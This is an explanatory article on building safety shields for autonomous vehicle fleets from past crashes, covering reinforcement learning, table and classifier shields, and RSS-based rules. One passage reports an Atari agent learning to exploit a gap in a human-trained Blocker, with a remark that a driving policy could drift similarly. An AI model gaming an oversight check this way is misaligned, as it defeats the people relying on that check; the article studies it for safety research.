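# Learning safety rules from crashes across a fleet of autonomous vehicles

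## Catastrophic actions, shields and fleets that learn

An autonomous vehicle is a car driven by software, and a fleet is a group of such cars running the same software. A mistake by one car is therefore evidence of how all the others would behave in the same situation, so researchers and operators have looked for ways to use a single crash to change how the whole fleet drives. One proposal is to write the mistake down as a rule that every car checks before it acts. A human driver who hits the car in front may drive more carefully afterwards, but other drivers do not learn from the crash.

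Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, made the proposal precise. Their motivating example is a car that is still learning to balance travel time, fuel, comfort and safety. Its makers can tolerate clumsy braking or a badly chosen lane for a while, since the car has to try things to improve. But once one car has rear-ended another vehicle, they want no car in the fleet to do so again. They expected such a fleet to become monotonically safer, meaning that it gets safer over time and never becomes less safe. Shperberg, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Rule-Based Shield*, then moved the work from a toy grid to simulated roads.

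### One driving decision

Both papers use reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. For a car travelling at 25 metres per second, 30 metres behind a slower van, the *state* is where the vehicles are, how fast they are going, which way they point and what the road looks like at that moment. An *action* is something the car can do next. The simulator in *A Rule-Based Shield* has five actions: speed up by 5 metres per second, slow down by the same amount, move one lane left, move one lane right, or keep the same lane and speed.

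The *policy* is the function that chooses the next action from what the car observes. In these papers it gives each action a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. After each action, the software receives a *reward*, a number that is higher for better results. In the simulator, high speed increases the reward and a collision reduces it. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward over the trip, with later rewards counting for less. If the discount factor is 0.9 per step, a reward of 1 ten steps from now counts as about 0.35 now.

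This set-up is called a Markov decision process. Real cars face a harder version, a partially observable Markov decision process, because their sensors never capture the full state. The simulated car receives the position, speed and heading of itself and the ten nearest vehicles, plus the location of obstacles, but nothing about whether the van's driver is about to brake. A safe situation and an unsafe one can therefore produce identical sensor readings. Shperberg and colleagues treat the observation as if it were the state and report that this approximation worked well enough in their simulator, but that doesn't show it would work on a street.

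### The hidden safety label

An ordinary decision process has only rewards, so it represents a crash as a very low reward. The 2022 papers add a safety label L(s, a) for every state s and action a. The label is 1 if taking that action in that state is safe and 0 if it leads to an unacceptable outcome such as a collision. A *catastrophic action* is one with label 0. The label depends on the state as well as the action, so speeding up is safe on an empty road but catastrophic a few metres behind a braking van.

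The car doesn't get these labels in advance and has to learn them from experience. Shperberg and colleagues point out that if the designers knew all the catastrophic actions, they could solve the problem by deleting them. In *Learning a Shield*, the car receives the correct label immediately after each action, which the researchers call a strong assumption. In *A Rule-Based Shield*, it learns only that a collision has happened, and somebody else has to work out which earlier action caused it.

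The aim is then to collect as much reward as possible without letting any catastrophic action happen more than once. This constraint is much weaker than a ban on all crashes, because it allows each mistake to happen once and doesn't limit the number of different mistakes.

The label is worth sharing because it stays the same across tasks. The formal problem is a sequence of decision processes, each with its own roads, goals and rare events, but all with the same function L. One policy has to do well on all the tasks encountered so far. The researchers assume that the tasks come from a long-tailed distribution, with a few very common situations and many rare ones. Rear-ending the vehicle in front is a danger in almost any kind of driving, while most trips never involve a deer or a dog leaping into the road. A car that has learned about the danger of a dog in the road on a delivery run can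 use that knowledge on a school run, and so can another car.

A yes-or-no label is a simplification, though. Moving into a tight gap between two cars may end safely 999 times and in a crash once, depending on how another driver brakes. Shperberg and colleagues acknowledge that where chance plays a part, an action may have catastrophic effects only sporadically, which makes mistakes harder to detect. Mistakes are also harder to define, because somebody has to decide how likely a crash must be before the label becomes 0, and the formalism doesn't set that threshold.

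### How a shield changes a decision

A *shield* is a check between the policy and the vehicle that blocks actions marked unsafe in the current state. Shields predate the two papers. In 2018, Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues used them to enforce a safety requirement that the designer had supplied in advance. The new step in 2022 was to build the shield from the car's own catastrophes. Such a shield can be a table of recorded mistakes, a classifier or a set of written rules. Each written rule, called a *safety rule*, is a yes-or-no test of whether an action is forbidden in a given state. The *rule database* is the growing collection of these rules that every car in the fleet consults.

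Write π(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, and let S(s, a) be 1 if the shield allows the action and 0 if it forbids it. As long as the shield allows at least one action, the shielded policy is

π_S(a | s) = π(a | s) · S(s, a) / Z

where Z is the total probability that the policy had given to the allowed actions. Multiplying by S sets every forbidden action to zero, and dividing by Z scales the rest up so that they again add to 1. If the shield forbids everything, a separate default policy takes over and supplies the *default action*.

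Suppose the car behind the van is choosing among three actions, and the shield forbids speeding up. The policy had given the two allowed actions probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, so Z is 0.4.

| Action | Policy | Shield | After shielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep speed | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 |
| Slow down | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 |

The car now keeps its speed three times out of four, because the shield preserves the policy's three-to-one ratio between keeping speed and slowing down, regardless of which is better. Keeping speed may also be a mistake, one that no car in the fleet has made yet. In that case, the total chance of a bad action has fallen from 0.9 to 0.75, but the chance of this one has risen from 0.3 to 0.75. If a later crash adds keeping speed to the forbidden list, the car will slow down with probability 1.

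If slowing down is also forbidden, perhaps because a lorry is close behind, the outcome depends on the default action. Shperberg and colleagues mention doing nothing as one possible default, but in their experiments they picked at random among the forbidden actions. They note that a serious version would have to rank the bad outcomes by injury risk, impact energy, law and ethics, and they leave that to others. The formula also has a smaller gap. It switches to the default only when the shield forbids every action, so if some actions are allowed but the policy gives them all zero probability, Z is zero and the division is undefined. A policy that gives every action at least a small probability avoids this.

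Engineers can apply a shield to a finished policy or during training, when it also reduces the time the program spends on actions already known to be disastrous. In either case, the formula rests on the assumption that the shield is right. If a rule or classifier forbids a safe action (a *false alarm*), the shield removes that action even if it was the best one available.

### Why penalties and cost limits can let a mistake recur

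A seemingly simpler alternative to a shield is to attach a huge negative reward to crashes and rely on training to teach the vehicles to avoid them.

One objection to such a reward is that it ties what the program learns about safety to the task it was doing at the time. Many reinforcement learning methods estimate a value for each action in each state, which is the total reward to expect from then on. The value of speeding up behind the van might be −80, made up of −100 for the likely crash and +20 for the time saved. The program keeps only the sum. If the car moves from urgent deliveries to carrying passengers who dislike hard acceleration, the +20 is wrong and training has to estimate the value again, even though the danger of hitting the van hasn't changed. Shperberg and colleagues make this objection in general terms, arguing that values depend on the task and safety mostly doesn't.

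The other objection is that the penalty can wear off. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) studies deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate these values. A single network covers every state, so an adjustment made for common situations can also shift its estimates for rare ones. The network trains on a replay buffer, which stores past experience and often keeps only the most recent. While the car is still crashing, the buffer contains crashes and the estimates for dangerous actions stay low. Once the policy avoids the danger, no new crashes arrive, the old ones drop out of the buffer, and nothing in the training data keeps those estimates low. The policy can then drift back to the mistake, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

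Keeping all past experience doesn't prevent this forgetting, because the share of crashes in the data shrinks towards zero. If there were ten crashes in 100 million recorded steps of driving, and training batches of 32 steps were drawn at random, about one batch in 310,000 would contain a crash. Lipton and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians every so often to be reminded not to.

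Lipton and colleagues' remedy, intrinsic fear, uses a second network trained to estimate the probability F(s) that a state s leads to catastrophe within a set number of steps. Each of its training batches draws half its examples from a separate store of dangerous states and half from a separate store of safe ones. Catastrophes are rare enough that the program can keep every dangerous state permanently. When the program updates the main network's value for an action, it subtracts λF(s′) from the target, where s′ is the state that the action led to and λ sets the size of the penalty. They also prove that if the best policy enters dangerous states with probability at most ε, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policy learned under an accurate fear model loses at most λε in average reward.

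That theorem limits the loss of reward but not the number of catastrophes, and a large enough reward can still outweigh the intrinsic fear penalty. The evidence for forgetting comes from small control problems and Atari games, so it shows that forgetting can happen but not how often it would happen in a modern driving system. Shperberg and colleagues, citing earlier studies, warn of the opposite failure, in which penalties spread too far and the policy becomes so timid that it achieves very little.

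Constrained reinforcement learning separates safety from the reward. Each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the program maximises expected reward while keeping the expected total cost below a threshold d. If a crash has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and there is no discounting, then a threshold of 0.01 permits one crash per hundred trips on average. Shperberg and colleagues set this threshold for the two constrained methods in their comparison. The constraint does not distinguish a hundred crashes caused by different mistakes from the same rear-end collision repeated a hundred times. The designer can lower d, but Shperberg and colleagues observe that a car can easily satisfy a strict enough threshold by not moving. They make the same criticism of methods that limit the risk of very bad outcomes instead of the average cost.

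This criticism is fair if the aim is never to repeat a mistake, but it is a weaker argument for shields in general. A cost limit addresses the total number of crashes, which is presumably what other road users care about. A car whose shield stops it from repeating any past mistake can still crash often by making new ones. A designer could use both methods, since they control different quantities.

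### Learning in the car and learning at the company

In both papers' simulations, each agent does its own learning as it drives. Ten agents, each meeting its own sequence of situations, represent a fleet whose cars drive around the same city every day. When the agents share a shield, an entry resulting from one agent's mistake immediately applies to the other nine.

A company can also learn centrally. The cars collect data, engineers train a new policy on the company's computers and test it, and the company installs a *release*, a version of the driving software, across the fleet. The policy in each car doesn't change between releases. The 2022 proposal doesn't strictly need learning in the car. *Learning a Shield* suggests checking every future policy against the database of known catastrophic actions before deployment, and a company could do that centrally.

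Public accounts suggest that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, trains its driving model centrally. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a program called the Critic flags poor driving in the fleet's logs. Waymo generates better alternatives for those events, trains the driving model on them and tests the result in simulation. It deploys the model only after its safety process has found no unreasonable risk. Any reinforcement learning takes place in the simulator, and the cars run smaller models distilled from ones too big to run on board. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), published in August, describes the same sequence of extracting data, labelling it, retraining and validating. Neither account describes a car changing its own driving model, though neither expressly rules it out.

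Tesla's documents are less detailed but support the same conclusion. In its report on the second quarter of 2025, when it launched its first robotaxi service in Austin, Tesla (2025) described neural networks trained on data from a global fleet of millions of vehicles. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of evidence for European regulators about its supervised driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), describes a network that learns to imitate good human driving from a large collection of training clips. A table in a file from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, lists software changes delivered "over the air" in 2025 to Summon, a feature that moves a Tesla with nobody at the wheel. One change made the check for a blocked front camera stricter because the old check had missed some cases of snow and condensation. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, had already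 used Tesla's 2019 material to describe the whole cycle, in which data from sold cars goes into new models that then reach all vehicles in a synchronous update.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software may start to learn individual owners' preferences. LatestLY's *Tesla Full Self-Driving Update* (2026) reproduces a post of 17 June in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that upcoming versions of FSD would remember where each user likes to park. According to a Chinese news report, *特斯拉FSD更懂车主了！马斯克剧透智驾新进展，正个性化学习车主驾驶偏好* (赵, 2026), he extended the idea to driving habits more generally a month later, but Tesla had not said whether this learning would take place in the car or in the cloud. In either case, learning one owner's preferences would not stop another car from repeating a crash.

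Deployed fleets therefore differ from the 2022 simulations in how they share lessons. A fix learned from a crash reaches the other cars only through a software release. Until then, every other car can still make the same mistake unless the operator restricts where or how the fleet drives. The delay does give the operator time to test the fix before a thousand cars depend on it. Retraining also stores the fix in the same network as everything else the car has learned, so later training may weaken it, as with the penalties above. A shield keeps the prohibition separate from the policy, so a new policy cannot undo it.

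Waymo says its cars have a similar safeguard, an onboard validation layer that checks every trajectory the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls this layer a "hard backstop" for plans that break a limit or risk a collision. It checks whole trajectories, whereas the papers' shield checks single actions. Waymo also describes it as AI-based, so it is more than a list of written rules. The 2022 proposal centers on adding a new prohibition after each crash, and Waymo does not say that its layer does this.

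## Recording forbidden actions

Suppose a car was following 30 metres behind a van, both travelling at 20 metres per second, when its policy made it speed up. The van braked and the car hit it. An investigation found that speeding up was the mistake. The operator now has one state and one action on record, and wants no car in the fleet to repeat the combination. It could store the exact pair in a table, train a classifier on this and other examples, or have someone write a rule. No car is likely to meet exactly the same traffic again, so the important difference between these methods is how they treat similar situations.

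### A table of past mistakes

A table shield stores each catastrophic state-action pair (s, a) unchanged. Before the car acts, the software looks up the current state paired with each available action and forbids any action whose pair is in the table. Shperberg and colleagues used this design for the toy grid in *Learning a Shield*.

The table forbids only the recorded mistakes, so it raises no false alarms if those really were mistakes. It also blocks an exact repeat of a recorded mistake in every car that has a copy of the table, whatever the car's task. The only exception is a state in which the table forbids every action, because the default policy then has to take one of them.

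This guarantee is of very little use on a road. An entry that forbids speeding up at a gap of 30.0 metres does not forbid it at 29.9 metres, where it is slightly more dangerous. In *A Rule-Based Shield*, Shperberg and colleagues found that a simulated car almost never visited the same state twice, so the table performed no better than having no shield.

Even with rounded measurements, states would recur too rarely. If four numbers describe each of the eleven vehicles in the simulated car's observations, rounding each number to one of ten levels still leaves 10⁴⁴ possible states. Coarser rounding reduces that number but groups safe and unsafe situations into the same state. If one level covered every gap from 30 to 60 metres, the software would forbid speeding up at 59 metres because of a crash at 30.

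The table also grows with every new mistake. Shperberg and colleagues suggest deleting entries that the cars rarely meet, such as those that have gone longest without a match, reasoning that a better policy will never repeat many of the mistakes of early training. But deleting an entry removes the protection against that mistake, and entries about rare hazards would be deleted first. Catastrophic forgetting can bring back even the mistakes of early training. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained a program to play the video game Pong while a shield blocked one kind of move. After the program had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a blocked move still varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

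Another way to save memory is a Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom described in 1970. It consists of m bits, all initially 0, and k hash functions. Each hash function maps a state-action pair to the position of one of the bits. The position looks random but is always the same for a given pair. To store a pair, the software sets the bits at its k positions to 1. To check a pair, it reads the bits at those positions. If any bit is 0, the pair is not in the filter. If all are 1, the filter reports a match, although other pairs may have set those bits.

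A Bloom filter therefore never misses a stored pair but sometimes raises a false alarm. After n pairs have gone in, the chance that a new pair triggers one is about

(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

With a million stored mistakes, ten million bits and seven hash functions, the false alarm rate is about 0.8%. The filter uses 1.25 megabytes, compared with about 176 megabytes for a table with four bytes for each of the 44 numbers in a state. Storing another million mistakes in the same filter would raise the false alarm rate to about 14%.

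Even at a false-positive rate of 0.8%, a car that checks five actions every second would wrongly block at least one safe action in about 4% of those seconds, or more than twice a minute, and sometimes that action would be braking. Doubling the number of bits and hash functions reduces the rate to less than one in 10,000. An operator can't safely delete an entry from an ordinary Bloom filter, because clearing its bits might erase other entries, so correcting an action wrongly recorded as a mistake means rebuilding the filter. The filter still recognises only exact pairs, so a smaller table doesn't help with states that never recur. Those states are the problem for a real fleet, which is unlikely to have a million crashes to store.

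Engineers can also fill in a table without waiting for crashes. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe existing techniques that calculate in advance which actions are safe in each possible state of a system and store the answers in a table. The table covers states that no car has visited, but it requires a correct model of the system, and the number of states explodes in the same way.

### A trained classifier

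A classifier replaces the list with a function, typically a neural network, that takes an observation o and an action a and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Shperberg and colleagues write it as S_ψ(o, a), where ψ denotes the network's weights. Training pushes the output towards 1 for safe actions and towards 0 for catastrophic ones. A programmer can use the network as a shield by picking a threshold and forbidding every action that scores below it. The network's size and the time each check takes don't depend on the number of crashes used in training.

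A classifier trained on a crash at 30 metres can generalise, so it will probably also give speeding up a low score at 29.9 metres, and perhaps at 25. But nothing determines where the low scores end. The network may forbid speeding up at 80 metres, or allow it at 30 metres behind a lorry because all its examples involved vans. It may even allow the recorded mistake, since training only reduces the average error over all the examples.

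The shortage of crashes makes this worse. If one action in 10,000 is catastrophic, a network that calls everything safe is right 99.99% of the time and has little reason to improve. Shperberg and colleagues therefore use equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples in every training update, as Lipton and colleagues did for their fear network. The network's weights are adjusted to minimise

L(ψ) = − (average of log S_ψ(o, a) over safe examples) − (average of log(1 − S_ψ(o, a)) over unsafe examples)

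A network that outputs 0.99 for every example has a loss of about 0.01 on each safe example and 4.6 on each unsafe one. Its average loss over the raw data would be about 0.01, because unsafe examples are so scarce. Adding the average loss on safe examples to the average loss on unsafe ones gives about 4.6, and training has to change the network to reduce it.

Balancing the training data can lead to many false alarms, because half of the training examples are catastrophic but only one in 10,000 actions on the road is. Suppose the classifier catches 99% of catastrophic actions and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. In a million checks, it would block 99 of the 100 catastrophic actions, along with 9,999 safe ones. Many of these false alarms will be harmless because the policy will have another good action available, but the classifier doesn't ensure that it will.

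Moving the threshold reduces either misses or false alarms but increases the other. Saunders and colleagues prioritized avoiding misses. In their experiments, a person watched a program play an Atari game for about four and a half hours and blocked its catastrophic moves before they took effect. The researchers stored every state, action and human decision, and trained a network, the Blocker, to imitate those decisions. They describe starting with a threshold strict enough to cause many false alarms, then relaxing it until the program could learn the game. For two of the three games, they gave safe and unsafe examples equal total weight, which has much the same effect as equal sampling.

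In Pong the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was shooting the player's own defensive barriers. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games. The Pong Blocker also worked, without retraining, on programs with different designs, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. This is encouraging for a fleet, which would want to keep its shield when the policy changes.

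Road Runner was harder because the catastrophe, losing a life on the first level, can happen in more varied ways. Dying at the right moment also let the program replay part of the level and collect more points, so training rewarded it for finding deaths that the Blocker missed. After 16 million frames it found one, by waiting for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labelling mistakes in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which reduced the death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

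A driving policy gains from going faster and leaving smaller gaps, though not from crashing. If it continues to train behind a classifier, it may therefore drift towards states where the classifier wrongly permits higher speeds or smaller gaps. Testing the classifier on data from the old policy wouldn't reveal this.

*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) also trained blockers on human decisions, using 500 to 2,000 steps of oversight. At three of the four training sizes, its model-based blocker reached 100% recall, meaning it missed none of the unsafe actions in the test data. This is a weaker guarantee than a table gives, because a classifier that misses none of 100 unsafe test cases could still have a true miss rate of about 3%.

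The number of examples matters even more for a fleet. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophic example. For Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which makes about four hours. Once the program had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from a program that was already this careful would have taken 110 days.

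Collecting those 120 examples in Pong did no harm, because a person blocked each move in time. A fleet that learns only from its own crashes would have to crash 120 times to collect as many, when the aim is to learn from the first crash. It could add near misses and simulated crashes, but then it would no longer be learning only from its own crashes, and somebody would have to label the added examples. Pong's forbidden zone was also very simple to learn.

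Shperberg and colleagues suggest a hybrid that forbids an action if either a table or a classifier forbids it. The table guarantees that no mistake is repeated exactly, and the classifier covers similar mistakes. Because traffic states vary continuously, the table would almost never find a match, so the hybrid would miss nearly everything the classifier missed.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving* (Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues, 2019) instead combines a learned predictor with a handwritten rule. The rule requires a minimum gap to other vehicles that depends on relative speed. If an action would break the rule, the software replaces it with holding speed, braking or braking hard. The predictor, a recurrent neural network suited to sequences, predicts the next few states, and the program receives a penalty if any of them would break the gap rule.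 In simulation, adding the predictor led to fewer collisions than using the handwritten rule alone. The predictor affects only the reward, so only the handwritten rule can block an action.

### Written rules

For each safety rule, write p(s, a) = 0 if it forbids action a in state s, and 1 otherwise. In the simulator experiments the rules were short pieces of Python code or logical formulas. After a crash, the mistake analyst, the person or program that finds the mistake behind it, supplies a set of rules P_t. Shperberg and colleagues impose two requirements on this set:

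1. At least one rule forbids the observed mistake, so p(s, a) = 0 for some p in P_t.
2. No rule forbids a safe action. Whenever p(s′, a′) = 0 for any state and action, the true safety label L(s′, a′) is 0 as well.

The rule database is the union of all the sets so far, including any rules P₀ that the designers wrote before the first drive. The shield forbids an action if at least one rule in the database forbids it, so adding a rule never allows an action that was already forbidden. If every rule meets the second requirement and forbids only catastrophic actions, the whole database does too. The set of forbidden actions then grows with each crash but never includes an action that isn't catastrophic. The claim that the fleet becomes monotonically safer is based on this reasoning.

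The car looks up an action by running the tests on it, which takes at most 150 short calculations per decision with five actions and 30 rules. The car can also draw an action from the policy, test it, and draw again if a rule forbids it. Each allowed action then has the same probability of being chosen as it would if the forbidden actions were removed first, as long as the policy gives at least one allowed action a nonzero probability.

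Both requirements are weaker than they seem. The second refers to the true label L, which nobody has, so the analyst can't check a rule against it. Shperberg and colleagues admit that human experts may break this requirement and argue that false alarms are tolerable if they reduce reward only slightly. But a rule that reduces reward only slightly can still forbid the one action that would have avoided a crash, and several such rules can conflict. An analyst could satisfy the first requirement with a rule, equivalent to a single table entry written as code, that only forbids speeding up at 20 metres per second exactly 30 metres behind a van. That rule also meets the second requirement.

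How much the fleet learns from a crash therefore depends on the analyst. Shperberg and colleagues put two mistakes in the same *mistake class* if every set of rules the analyst might supply forbids both or neither. When one mistake in a class causes a crash, the new rules must forbid it, and so they forbid the rest of the class too. If the analyst writes a general rule about following distances, a single crash can rule out a huge number of possible rear-end collisions. If the analyst can only copy down what happened, each class contains one mistake, and the fleet has to crash once for every mistake it learns to avoid.

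The main mistakes in the simulator were hitting the vehicle in front, colliding during a lane change, hitting an oncoming vehicle, hitting an object, and braking so that the car behind could not stop in time. Fewer than thirty rules covered all the mistakes in training.

### A rule against rear-end collisions

For most of these rules, Shperberg and colleagues could draw on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of careful driving from Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) bases RSS on five common-sense principles: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

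Stopping distances turn the first principle into a rule. A car that brakes at b metres per second squared from speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops. With b = 5, this is v²/10, so a car needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second and 62.5 metres from 25 metres per second.

Return to the car and the van, both at 20 metres per second. Suppose the car makes one decision per second and changes speed at once when it does. In the worst case the van starts braking now, and the car can't start braking until its next decision. If the car speeds up, it covers 25 metres in that second and another 62.5 while braking, or 87.5 in all. The van stops after 40. To avoid a collision, the gap between them has to be more than

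25 + 62.5 − 40 = 47.5 metres

If the car holds its speed, it covers 20 metres and then 40, so it needs a gap of 20 + 40 − 40 = 20 metres. If it slows to 15 metres per second, it covers 15 metres and then 22.5, a total of 37.5, which is less than the van's 40, so any gap is enough. At 30 metres, the rule forbids speeding up and allows the other two actions. The result is the same at 29.9 metres and at every other gap between 20 and 47.5, and the same formula works for other speeds.

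Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The smallest safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

or zero if that is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is the most it might accelerate during that time, b is how hard it will brake afterwards, and B is the hardest the front car might brake. With ρ = 1 and the other three set to 5, the formula gives 45 metres for the car behind the van. The difference of 2.5 metres arises because the formula has the car gain speed gradually over the second, while the calculation above has it travel at 25 metres per second from the start.

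The simplified test printed in *A Rule-Based Shield* does not match this derivation. It requires (v_r + 5) − (v_r + 5)²/10 to be less than d + 6 − v_f²/10, where d is the distance between the cars and 6 metres is the length of a vehicle. At 20 metres per second that is true at every gap, so the test can't be used to separate safe gaps from unsafe ones. Both braking terms need plus signs. The sign of the 6 also looks doubtful, since measuring from centre to centre would mean subtracting a vehicle length from the distance. These are probably printing errors, because the paper's description of the rule in words agrees with the stopping distances.

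An action that passes the test also leaves the car at least one action that will pass at the next decision. If the car holds its speed at 30 metres and the van brakes for one second, the van travels 17.5 metres and the car travels 20, which leaves a gap of 27.5 metres. The van has then slowed to 15 metres per second, and the car can still slow to 15 because that needs a gap of only 15 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the same kind of step-by-step argument to prove that a car following RSS never hits the one in front. Their proof also relies on a "proper response", which means that once the gap is too small, the car must brake by at least b after the response time. RSS therefore specifies what the car has to do, whereas the shield only removes actions and lets the policy choose among the rest.

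### What the rule assumes about other drivers

The proof holds only if the van brakes no harder than B. In the example B was 5, the same as the car's own braking, but emergency braking can be harder. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) treats b as comfortable braking by the rear car and B as emergency braking by the front one, so B should normally be larger. Raising it changes the answer at 30 metres:

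| Hardest braking by the van | Gap needed to slow down | Gap needed to hold speed | Gap needed to speed up | Forbidden at 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 0 m | 20 m | 47.5 m | Speeding up |
| 8 m/s² | 12.5 m | 35 m | 62.5 m | Speeding up, holding speed |
| No limit | 37.5 m | 60 m | 87.5 m | All three |

If the value of B is too low, the rule will allow actions that end in a crash when a van brakes harder than expected. If it is too high, cars have to leave gaps that are impractical in ordinary traffic, and in the last row the shield has no action left to allow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set reasonable values, which could vary with the road surface. On a slippery road where both vehicles can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, speeding up needs a gap of 62.5 metres, but a rule with dry-road numbers would allow it at 50. A rule learned from a crash on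 a dry road therefore won't prevent the corresponding crash in the rain unless the analyst includes road grip in the rule.

The meaning of the second requirement, to forbid nothing safe, also depends on these assumptions. Most of the time, a car that speeds up 30 metres behind a van doesn't crash, because the van doesn't brake. If "safe" means that no crash followed, the RSS rule forbids many safe actions and fails the requirement. If it means that no crash could possibly follow, hardly any action is safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car boxed in on a busy highway can't rule out being hit, whatever it does, and that avoiding such situations would mean staying in the parking lot. The requirement therefore makes sense only after somebody has decided how badly other drivers might behave.

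A rule can also state a probability. In an example from AIhub, *Safe reinforcement learning via probabilistic logic shields* (2023) has a rule that accelerating towards an obstacle in front causes a crash with probability 0.9. If the sensors report such an obstacle with probability 0.8, the chance that accelerating causes a crash is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Similar rules give turning left a crash probability of 0.08 and turning right 0.2. The shield then makes safer actions more likely by multiplying the policy's probability for each action by the chance that the action avoids a crash (0.28, 0.92 and 0.8), and rescaling the results to sum to 1. If the policy gave accelerating, turning left and turning right probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the shield would change them to 0.336, 0.184 and 0.48.

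This approach accounts for uncertain sensors and unpredictable drivers, which a yes-or-no rule can't do. But the car in the example still accelerates one time in three, so this shield doesn't stop it from repeating a mistake.

### Rules that change and rules inferred from data

Adding a rule after a crash changes what the shield has to enforce. This is easy with a rule database, because engineers just add the new test to the list. It is harder with shields that engineers compute in advance by working through a system's possible futures. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, note that engineers have traditionally designed such a shield for one fixed safety requirement, and they develop shields for requirements that change while the system is running. They compute these shields from a stated requirement instead of learning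 them from crashes, so someone still has to turn a crash into a new requirement.

Software can also infer rules from experience. *Efficient Open-world Reinforcement Learning via Knowledge Distillation and Autonomous Rule Discovery*, by Nikonova, Xue and Renz, proposes using spatial information from a program's earlier interactions to infer rules that help it avoid danger in unfamiliar states. An inferred rule is easier to read than a neural network, and an engineer can inspect it before a fleet adopts it. But it still generalises from a limited number of examples, so it can err in both directions like a classifier, and writing it in logic doesn't make it meet the second requirement.

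Even carefully designed rules leave gaps. RSS has separate formulas for different situations. As *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains, its safe distance for oncoming cars assumes that both will brake, while for cars going the same way only the follower has to react. In one simulator run that Shperberg and colleagues describe, two other vehicles collided at an intersection and the impact pushed one into the path of the learning car, which hit it. The first collision was easy to predict, but RSS did not account for how it would change the motion of the vehicle ahead. The learning car could have avoided the crash by slowing down in anticipation of the first collision, but no RSS rule required it to.

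## From a crash to a rule

The intersection crash shows that a car's best chance to avoid a collision can come well before its last action. An analyst who looked only at the last action would write a rule against the wrong action. The car's log doesn't identify the mistake, so the first job after a crash is to find out which action it was.

### Why the last action is often not the mistake

In *Learning a Shield*, Shperberg and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chain of states:

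s₁ → s₂ → s₃ → … → sₙ

The last state, sₙ, is the crash. The car has two actions in each earlier state, and both lead to the next state in the chain. Once the car is in s₁, it will crash whatever it does, so the mistake is the action that took it into s₁.

Suppose the fleet always attributes a crash to the last action. After the first crash, it forbids one of the two actions in the state just before sₙ. The next car takes the other action and crashes too. The shield now forbids both, so cars use the default action and keep crashing, with nothing new to record. A more careful system could treat a state with no allowed actions as if it were a crash, and attribute it to whichever action led there. That would eventually work, but it takes two crashes per state. With ten states in the chain before the crash, the fleet needs 20 crashes to forbid both actions in every state, and only the 21st reveals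 the mistake.

The same thing can happen on a road. Suppose a lorry has stopped in a single-lane tunnel and a car is approaching it at 25 metres per second. The car makes one decision per second, and slowing down cuts its speed by 5 metres per second at once. To stop from 25, it travels 20, 15, 10 and 5 metres in successive seconds, or 50 metres in all. (This is less than the 62.5 metres given earlier, because here the speed drops at the start of each second.) The log might look like this:

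| Decision | Distance to lorry | Speed | Distance needed to stop | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 m | 25 m/s | 50 m | Hold speed |
| 2 | 40 m | 25 m/s | 50 m | Slow down |
| 3 | 20 m | 20 m/s | 30 m | Slow down |
| 4 | 5 m | 15 m/s | 15 m | Slow down, then crash |

The car could still have stopped in time when it made its first decision, but not when it made its second. Its last three actions were the best available. The final action was to brake five metres behind a stopped lorry, so a rule against it would forbid braking in that situation.

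A state is doomed if every possible sequence of later actions ends in a crash. The mistake is the action that takes the car from a state that isn't doomed into one that is. If actions have fixed results, every drive that starts in a state that isn't doomed and ends in a crash contains exactly one mistake, because a car can't leave the doomed states once it enters them.

This definition places the mistake at the last moment when perfect driving would have helped, which may not be the best place for a rule. If the car comes round a blind bend at 25 metres per second and first sees the lorry 52 metres away, it can only just stop. If it hesitates for a second, the definition counts the hesitation as the mistake, but most engineers would probably prefer a rule about speed on blind bends.

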